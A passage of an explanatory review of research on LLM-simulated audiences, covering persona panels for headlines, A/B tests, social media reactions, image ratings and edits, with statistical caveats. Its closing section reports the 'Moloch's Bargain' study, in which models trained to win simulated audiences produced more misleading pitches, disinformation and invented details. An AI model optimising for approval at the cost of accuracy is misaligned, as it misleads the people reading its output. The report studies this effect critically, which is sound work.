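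The generic reader had a clear lead on every measure except picking the worst headline. In each of 51 tests, the generic reader run on Gemini gave every headline the same score, which left tau-b undefined. In the 136 tests where both conditions had a tau-b value, the generic reader led by 0.222, slightly less than the difference between the averages in the table.

### How far the headline result goes

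Maiorano began with 1,695 tests and kept the 190 in which the best headline beat every other by a statistically significant margin. Each model had complete data for 188 of them. The results therefore cover only tests with a clear winner, and the gap might be different where headlines performed almost equally well. Upworthy's editors could also stop a test after looking at the early results, which makes the significance tests less reliable.

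Upworthy may also have failed to assign headlines properly at random between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. If different kinds of visitors saw different headlines, the click rates reflect the visitors as well as the headlines. Of the 190 selected tests, 42 overlapped with this period. Without them, GPT-4.1's generic reader still clearly led, by 0.272 in tau-b and 22.4 percentage points in picking the winner. With Gemini, the generic reader's lead in picking the winner shrank from 15.7 to 11.4 points, and its lead in tau-b fell to 0.157, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.030 to 0.346. The evidence that Gemini's generic reader ranks headlines better is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

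A supplementary comparison using Reddit posts favoured the personas. People had posted the same images under different titles, and the task was to pick the title with the highest share of upvotes. The panel picked correctly 40.3% of the time and the generic reader 30.2%. However, both conditions' full rankings of the titles had little relation to the real ranking. The surviving records also don't show exactly how Maiorano collected the scores or chose the 600 sets of titles, so the reversal may not be due to Reddit itself.

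The study does not show why the personas did worse on Upworthy. None of six ways of combining their scores predicted as well as the generic reader, so simple averaging is probably not the whole problem. Another possible cause is the dislikes written into the personas. Six of the ten mention disliking some style of headline, such as clickbait or internet slang, but people may click on headlines they dislike. The generic reader found one real winner that the panel missed, "Bookmark This For When You're Sad And Instantly Be 100 Times Happier". Running the panel without the stated dislikes would test this explanation.

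### Personas built from shopping records

Personas did much better in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026). An A/B test shows two versions of something to different groups of users and compares their behaviour. The researchers took 40 tests of marketing designs from an online shop, half measuring clicks and half subscriptions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which version did better. A model had written the 935 personas from customers' shopping records.

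| What the model received | Correct on clicks | Correct on subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Personas from shopping records | 75% | 80% |
| The same personas, demographics only | 65% | 30% |
| One generic shopper | 40% | 60% |
| No persona | 45% | 65% |

There were 20 tests of each kind, so the difference on clicks is 15 correct predictions versus nine. The comparison is also uneven, because the full personas supplied 935 answers per test, while the generic shopper and the no-persona baseline each supplied one. Benomar and colleagues randomised the order of the versions for each persona, so any preference for the first or second position could largely cancel out across the personas' answers, but not in a single answer. Some of the apparent benefit of personas may therefore come from asking many times. The headline study ruled out this explanation by collecting 30 scores per condition.

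How the question was asked mattered at least as much as the personas. Accuracy in predicting clicks was 75% when each persona rated the two versions side by side, but 40% when it rated them separately. Maiorano's prompts presented headlines separately, so both the panel and the generic reader might have done better if they had compared the headlines directly.

A larger set of marketing tests gave less encouraging results. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), a model simulated 1,000 of the actual customers in each of 67 past tests, using profiles of their behaviour. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of tests. But always predicting that the new version would do better was right 57% of the time, and the real tests were so noisy that repeating one would reproduce its direction only about 69% of the time. The model also tended to predict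 improvements, which were more common in the data. Hut and Masoero therefore don't treat the 70% as clear evidence that the model could tell good changes from bad ones.

The simulation also greatly exaggerated the effects, with an average error several times the typical real effect. The researchers corrected the model's answers using what the same customers had done before each test, and in 16 tests this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. The correction helps estimate how much a change matters. But most real effects were small, so much of the gain could come from shrinking the predictions, and shrinking them wouldn't help a company choose the better version.

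### Predicting one person's reactions

Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media*, found that a persona could to some extent predict the reactions of the person it described. The headline study instead asked how a whole audience would behave. Bojić and colleagues showed 56 social media posts to 1,511 people in Serbia, who said whether they would like, dislike, comment on or share each one, or do nothing. The researchers turned each person's survey answers into personas and had 27 models predict the same reactions.

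In the first part of the study, the models matched 70.7% of the individual reaction labels. Predicting that nobody would ever select any of the labels would have matched about 79%, because most people don't comment on or share most posts. The simulated people also reacted too often, choosing to do nothing 17% of the time, compared with 30% for the real participants. The simulated K-pop fans had similar trouble staying silent.

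The second part used the four best models and only the posts that a participant had said they would like or dislike. GPT-5.2 was right 67.0% of the time. Always predicting a like would have been right 69.7% of the time, but it would never have identified a dislike. Bojić and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which gives no credit for such a strategy:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

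Out of every 1,000 reactions, GPT-5.2's results correspond to about 484 likes predicted correctly (a), 213 likes mistaken for dislikes (b), 117 dislikes mistaken for likes (c) and 186 dislikes predicted correctly (d). This gives an MCC of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Of the reactions the model predicted would be dislikes, 47% were, compared with 30% of all reactions. This could help a creator find the people most likely to object to a post, but more than half of those the model flagged would have liked it.

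Without personas, the models were right only about 50% of the time, so the personas seem to have helped. The MCC of 0.29 may only partly reflect knowledge of individuals, though, because a model that recognised popular posts would get a positive MCC even if it treated all participants alike. Adding attitudes, habits and personality to basic demographics made little difference, changing accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for the two best models.

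A conventional classifier based on the words in the personas and posts outperformed GPT-5.2 on the same held-out reactions, with an MCC of 0.36 to GPT-5.2's 0.30. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on other reactions from the same participants, while GPT-5.2 had seen none. Without such data, a persona prompt may still be the best option. But the participants only said in a survey what they would do, so the study doesn't show how well either method predicts real clicks on a platform.

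### Changing minds and revising summaries

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, also matched each simulated person with a real one. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on topics such as universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six models then predicted each person's final opinion from a persona that included the person's initial opinion and familiarity with the topic.

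The researchers removed the demographic details, the personality traits or both for three of the models, and found no consistent effect on fidelity. With everything included, GPT-5 mini's predictions differed from the real opinions by an average of 0.011 points on a five-point scale. Without demographics and personality, the difference was −0.005. For Qwen3-32B, removing both raised the difference from 0.055 to 0.073. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. GPT-5 mini was typically wrong by about 0.8 points for an individual, and personas could have changed the size of such errors without changing the average.

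The initial opinion mattered far more. When the models had to infer it from the rest of the persona, all six produced final opinions that differed systematically from the real ones. Demographics and personality also did little to predict how the real participants changed their minds, so adding them to a persona could do little to improve a model's predictions. For the soup video, knowing that a viewer already thinks home-made soup is too much work would probably help more than knowing that she is 35.

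Even with the correct starting opinions, the models changed their minds more often than people did, but usually by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. The average Kendall correlation between a model's ranking of the three comments and the matching person's was between −0.04 and 0.02. People also disagreed about the comments, so no single ranking could have matched everyone. Still, simulated viewers probably won't be much help to a creator who wants to know which of her arguments is strongest.

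Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared simulated and real people as editors. The editors revised short summaries for an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers, to test whether a system could learn from the edits and write better first drafts. After a single edit by GPT-4o, two learning methods beat the version that didn't learn. With 30 human editors, one method brought no significant improvement. The other appeared to work, but its users had mostly deleted sentences, so the researchers didn't trust the result. They concluded that neither method was worth the extra computing, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

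GPT-4o's edited summaries for children were also nearly twice as long as people's, at 157 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 88. Gröner and Chiou suggest that a model makes more effort than a person and follows a more consistent style, which makes its preferences easier to learn. Their sample is small, with eight to 13 people per method. They also excluded 18 people who finished too quickly and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. If some of those people were behaving as ordinary users do, the real difference in effort is larger.

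### Learning from what audiences did

Instead of describing an audience to a model, researchers can train the model on the audience's past behaviour. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, did this with records of clicks, likes and watch time. For headlines, they used the same Upworthy archive as Maiorano but left out the period with the randomisation problem. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on tests from before October 2014. They gave it several headlines for the same article and trained it to assign each one a probability that matched its share of the clicks. They then had it pick the more successful headline in 2,892 pairs from later tests.

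| Method | Correct, all 2,892 pairs | Correct, sample of 600 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted as a reader | 53.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted without personas | 72.1% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with eight personas | – | 71.0% |
| Simple text classifier trained on the results | 74.7% | about 73% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on clicks | 86.5% | 87.0% |

The persona method was more elaborate than Maiorano's. A model wrote the eight personas, the prompt included examples, and the researchers fitted each persona's weight to real results. The method did about as well as Opus 5.5 without personas, but the two used different models, so the comparison doesn't show what the personas added. Training on clicks worked better than either approach. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training on the number of clicks each headline received.

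The prompted models misjudged the effect of question marks. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one, but the untrained Qwen model favoured them. Opus 5.5 picked them slightly less often than their rivals, but it still underestimated the disadvantage. After training on clicks, Qwen weighted question marks almost exactly as readers did.

Asking a model to play a reader may itself make its predictions less accurate. Jung and An asked three models which headline they would click, and separately which one had received more clicks. All three were less accurate when they answered as readers. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.5% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 61.4% to 51.1% for Haiku 5.5. In the headline study, both the personas and the generic reader had to say how likely they were to click, so playing a reader can't explain the difference between them. But a creator who wants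 a forecast may do better to ask for one directly.

Training on behaviour helped with some predictions more than others. For news clicks, it had no confirmed advantage over prompting Sonnet with a list of the reader's past clicks. That list improved both methods by about nine percentage points, so a record of someone's behaviour can also be useful in a prompt. For watch time, models given only text about the videos stayed close to chance, even after training.

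Likes on short videos were more predictable. Given titles and text derived from the frames, the trained model predicted correctly for 78% of 200 new videos, and Sonnet for 58%. But video length alone predicted likes fairly well, and Jung and An could not confirm the trained model's advantage after matching videos by length.

A creator would also need a lot of data to train such a model. The main headline model was trained on 7,537 sets of headlines. When it was trained on a random quarter of them, its accuracy fell to 77.8%, still above every prompted model but much closer to the simple text classifier. The trained model also only picks a headline, so if the cook wants to know why viewers might skip her video, she still has to ask them or a simulated audience.

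## Testing a simulated audience against real viewers' image ratings

The click records that Maiorano used don't identify the readers, so they can't show whether any persona matched a real reader. Some collections of image ratings describe the person who gave each rating. In *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (November 2026) used three such collections to test a simulated audience. They looked for a simpler explanation that didn't depend on the personas whenever the simulated audience agreed with real viewers.

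### One simulated viewer for every real rating

| Dataset | Images used | Rating scale | Ratings per image | What a persona contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | 2,000 photographs | 1 to 5 | 26 | Age, gender, education, experience with art and photography, personality scores |
| EVA | 4,070 photographs | 0 to 10 | 34 | Age, gender, region, level as a photographer, eyesight |
| LAPIS | 4,000 paintings | 0 to 100 | 23 | Nationality, age, gender, education, interest in art, eyesight |

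The researchers turned each rater's record into a short persona card. They gave the card to Qwen2-VL-7B, a small 2024 model that can read images, along with an image that person had rated. The model returned a score and a one-sentence comment. For the no-persona baseline, the model rated the same images the same number of times, but as an impartial judge rating the way a typical viewer would.

The model always gave its most likely answer, so the baseline was in effect one judgment per image. This setting also limited how much the personas could change the scores. If a card made a score of 7 more likely but 8 was still the most likely, the model still answered 8. On about half of the photographs, all the personas gave the same score.

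### Calibration helps with or without personas

The model's raw scores were mostly too high and too close together. They predicted an image's average rating less accurately than guessing the dataset's average every time. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad therefore calibrated the scores, using half the images to learn what human rating each model score usually corresponds to, then adjusting the scores for the other half to match.

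Suppose people give an average of 5.5 to the photographs the model scores 7, and 6 to those it scores 8. Calibration replaces 7 with 5.5 and 8 with 6. The method, isotonic regression, never gives a higher raw score a lower corrected value. If people gave an average of only 5.8 to the photographs the model scores 9, calibration would replace both 8 and 9 with the same value, between 5.8 and 6.

The table shows the average error in predicting an image's mean rating, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1.

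| | PARA photographs | EVA photographs | LAPIS paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, raw scores | 0.182 | 0.110 | 0.161 |
| Guessing the dataset's average | 0.103 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Personas, calibrated | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| No persona, calibrated | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.079 |

The personas look unnecessary for photographs, because the baseline in the last row, a single calibrated judgment, did slightly better than a panel of 26 or 34 simulated viewers. Without that comparison, the personas would look successful. The differences are statistically clear but tiny, with the baseline leading by about 0.02 points on PARA's five-point scale. The baseline may have had an advantage because its prompt asked for a typical viewer's rating, which is close to what the test measured. But on PARA it also predicted more accurately how much people liked a photograph's content and whether they would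 share it, which are more personal questions.

On paintings, the persona prompt was more accurate than the baseline by 0.65 points out of 100. But the persona prompt also said that some people love abstract art and others love only figurative work, while the baseline prompt said only that tastes differ widely. Either this added detail or the personas could explain the improvement. Using the same sentence about tastes in both prompts would help show which explanation is right.

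### What remains of the differences between groups

A creator may care less about the average viewer than about how groups differ. On LAPIS, people with a high interest in art rated paintings higher than other people did, and the personas reproduced this. To measure how well, the researchers took the gap between two groups' average ratings of each image and compared the predicted gaps p with the real gaps q:

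Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²)

The result is 1 if the predicted gaps are always proportional to the real ones, and negative if they are mostly in the wrong direction. For interest in art, it was 0.229, close to the 0.262 that the researchers estimate is the best possible result given how much real ratings vary.

However, a prediction can score well if it always has the same group rating images higher. Centring removes this advantage by subtracting the average gap from each gap. In an invented example, art lovers rate three paintings 8, 12 and 10 points higher than other viewers do, and the simulated audience predicts gaps of 5, 5 and 2.

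| | Painting A | Painting B | Painting C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted gap | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Real gap, centred | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted gap, centred | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The formula gives 0.93 for the original gaps and 0 for the centred ones. This simulated audience correctly predicts that art lovers give higher ratings, but its predictions contain no information about which paintings have the largest gap between the two groups.

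In the real data, centring reduced the agreement from 0.229 to 0.032. The model's errors may not explain the whole drop, because when the researchers split the real raters in half, the centred gaps in one half didn't predict those in the other either. Either the gap between art lovers and other viewers hardly changes from painting to painting, or there were too few raters per painting to measure the change. In both cases, the personas succeeded only in reproducing a general difference between art lovers and other viewers. A simple table of average gaps, measured on other people and other paintings, did slightly better than the personas.

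As a second check, the researchers compared the predictions for one half's cards with the ratings of the other half, who belonged to the same groups. The result for interest in art still held, but agreement on nationality fell from 0.092 with the people behind the cards to 0.021 with the others. The comparison with the others matters more to a creator, who will rarely have a record of each viewer.

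A similar drop occurred when the model voted on pairs of AI-generated images, using personas that gave only a real voter's country or language. Its majority choice matched the crowd's in 65.9% of pairs, compared with 60.0% for always picking the image from the more popular generator. Against voters whose personas the model had not received, its choice matched in 61.9% of pairs, compared with 61.5% for picking the more popular generator.

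On EVA, the predicted gaps tended to be in the opposite direction from the real ones, with scores of −0.033 for age and −0.126 for photographic level. Among real raters, the harshest age group was 21 to 25 and the harshest photographic level was amateur, while the model's ratings rose with age and experience. The prompt's instruction that attributes should shape "how critical or generous" the person is may have encouraged this simple rule. The result for photographic level is less certain than its score suggests, because the real gaps did not agree between the two halves of the raters.

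These results all come from one small model. *AesBiasBench* (2025) tested several other models, with up to 38 billion parameters, on LAPIS and found that adding a viewer's identity to the prompt made little difference to which demographic groups the models matched best.

### How much a profile could reveal

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad also asked whether these profiles contain enough information to predict individuals at all. For this they used only the human ratings and no language model. If a photograph averages 6 and one viewer gives it 4, her departure d from the crowd is −2. The researchers predicted such departures from people's profiles, and separately from each person's average departure on other images. They scored each prediction d̂ by how much better it was than a constant c:

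1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − c)²

| What the prediction used | PARA | EVA | LAPIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile, for new raters | −1.5% | −3.4% | −0.9% |
| Best single attribute, for new raters | 0.4% | none | 1.8% |
| The rater's own ratings of other images | 18% | 31% | 19% |

A negative value means the constant was more accurate. The profiles therefore explained none of the variation for people outside the data used to fit the prediction, while a person's own past ratings explained 18% to 31% of it.

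Both methods predict a single number per person, so they capture how harsh someone is in general but not which images she likes. A profile might still help predict which images she likes, but the researchers did not test this. Raters do have stable tastes to predict. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) measured how much each of 553 LAPIS raters preferred abstract to figurative art, and the preferences on one half of the paintings correlated 0.96 with those on the other half. None of the persona cards mention this preference. A creator who knows how a few of her viewers reacted to earlier videos should probably include those reactions in the viewers' personas before adding their ages, as Schwager and colleagues' results for replies on X also suggest.

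### Comments that fit the persona

The comments reflected the personas more clearly than the ratings did. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess one attribute of the persona from the words of the comment alone. They report its performance as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random comment from the group it is looking for than to a random comment from outside it. Ties count as half:

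AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Suppose a classifier is looking for comments by experts. It gives two experts' comments scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two beginners' comments scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The expert's comment scores higher in three of the four expert-beginner pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

The AUC was 0.58 for art experience on PARA and 0.70 for both photographic level on EVA and interest in art on LAPIS. It was about 0.5 for comments from the no-persona baseline, so the images themselves didn't reveal the attribute. Removing every word that appeared on a card barely changed the AUC, but only 0.3% of the EVA comments contained such a word, and paraphrases remained in all three datasets.

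On EVA, the classifier could often identify a persona's level of photography experience from a comment, even though the personas' ratings differed by experience in the opposite direction from real viewers' ratings. Because the simulated beginners and professionals sound different, a creator reading their comments might take them for realistic. The comments may also differ from what real beginners and professionals would write, but the researchers couldn't check this because the datasets contain no human comments.

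### Criticism as a guide to revision

A simulated audience might give good advice even if its ratings don't match those of real viewers. The design tool *FocusGen* (2026) relies on this by having each persona criticise a generated image and write a new prompt to improve it. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested a similar procedure on 100 photographs.

In each round, ten personas each named the change they most wanted, and the model merged their answers into a short instruction. An image editor applied the instruction to the original photograph three times. An automatic scorer then estimated how attractive people would find each result, on a scale of about 1 to 10. The system kept the highest-scoring result if it beat the best version so far and still resembled the original. Over ten rounds, this meant selecting from up to 30 edits.

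| Source of the instructions | Average gain in score | Photographs improved | Model calls per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten personas | 0.170 | 69% | 110 |
| One critic without a persona | 0.155 | 72% | 20 |
| The same general instruction every time | 0.164 | 84% | 0 |
| Eight general instructions in turn | 0.187 | 86% | 0 |

The third row used the sentence "Improve the overall aesthetic quality of this image." The personas' lead over it was 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.034, so the test detected no benefit from their criticism but doesn't rule out a small one.

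Most of the gain seems to come from choosing among many edits. The average edit hardly changed the score, no matter who suggested it. If 30 independent edits changed the score at random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would still raise the score by about 0.2. A creator who generates 30 titles and keeps the one with the highest score should expect a similar gain, even if the feedback behind the titles is worthless.

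The ten personas added little to one another, as one photograph of a cat shows. In the second round, all ten gave the picture 70 out of 100 and asked for the cat's green eyes to be removed. The editor painted flat cartoon eyes, and the system kept them because the score rose by 0.023. In the third round, all ten wanted the whiskers removed. The general instruction had already produced a better score on its first attempt, mainly by sharpening the fur.

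The test could not measure whether an edit suited a particular group, though tailoring to a group is the main reason to use personas. The scorer uses no information about the viewer, and no person judged the edits. If the personas had asked for a change that only amateur photographers like, the scorer might have given it a low score.

In *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026), high-school students made a ten-minute film with a video generator and revised it with the help of simulated viewers and film critics. The researchers based each persona on comments or reviews by one real person. At a school screening, 20 people gave the unrevised film an average of 2.4 out of 5 and the revised one 4.1. But the students decided what to change, and they didn't revise a version without simulated feedback, so ordinary revision might have achieved a similar improvement.

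### Training a model to win over the audience

A company could train a model to write whatever a simulated audience prefers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

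For each source a, the model wrote two messages, m₁ and m₂. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 personas, who each gave their thoughts and chose a message. The personas were short biographies of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method made the majority's choice m* more likely by minimising

−log P(m* | a)

The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict each persona's thoughts tᵢ, which adds a second term:

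−log P(m* | a) − Σ log P(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

The table shows the results of text feedback on 1,024 new sources per task. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading. It counted a sales pitch as misleading if it used an unfair or deceptive practice, and a message in the other two tasks if it included any number that was not in the source.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
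|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The improvement carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou tested. People chose between sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and they picked the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. Only 38 people made these choices, and the statistical test treated every choice as independent, so the evidence is a little weaker than the reported p-value implies. It is still good evidence that a simulated audience can push writing in a direction that people like. The study doesn't show whether the personas mattered, because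 it had no simulated audience without them for comparison, and a persona like Dorothy is unlikely to represent electronics shoppers well.

Gains from training an assistant with simulated users don't always carry over to real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose chat assistant on conversations with a model that played the user. In a test on writing tasks with 283 people, participants preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. The figure was 58.1% when the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Adding personas to the role-playing model seemed to help on an automatic benchmark, but the resulting assistant still did worse than the one trained with the fine-tuned model. The researchers did not test the persona version with people.

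One likely reason is that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones and found that the simulated users' feedback was uniformly positive, while real users expressed dissatisfaction. A model can also learn the habits of one simulated user. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user at first improved and then got worse when tested with a different one. Making the simulated user's replies more varied largely prevented the decline.

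The rise in misleading messages is the more worrying result of *Moloch's Bargain*, but its size varies a lot. The abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's result and amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter. For Llama's sales pitches, the increase is about three in 1,024, which is smaller than the variation in the judge's results when it repeatedly checked the untrained model's pitches. The increases for campaign statements are more consistent. Populist language in those statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of statements for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

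The check for disinformation was crude. It caught a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would have missed a false claim that contained no number. The study also didn't include a comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the extra training rather than the audience's preferences.

The type of persona mattered too. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often, and populist language and deceptive pitches still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not.

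The simulated customers probably rewarded invented details because they couldn't check them. Their prompt seems to have included the two pitches but not the original product description. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the description never mentioned the material. A customer who sees only the pitch would take that as a useful detail. The cook could have the same problem if she lets a simulated audience choose her title. "Lentil soup in ten minutes" may well win even if the soup takes forty, because the simulated viewers won't make it and find out.
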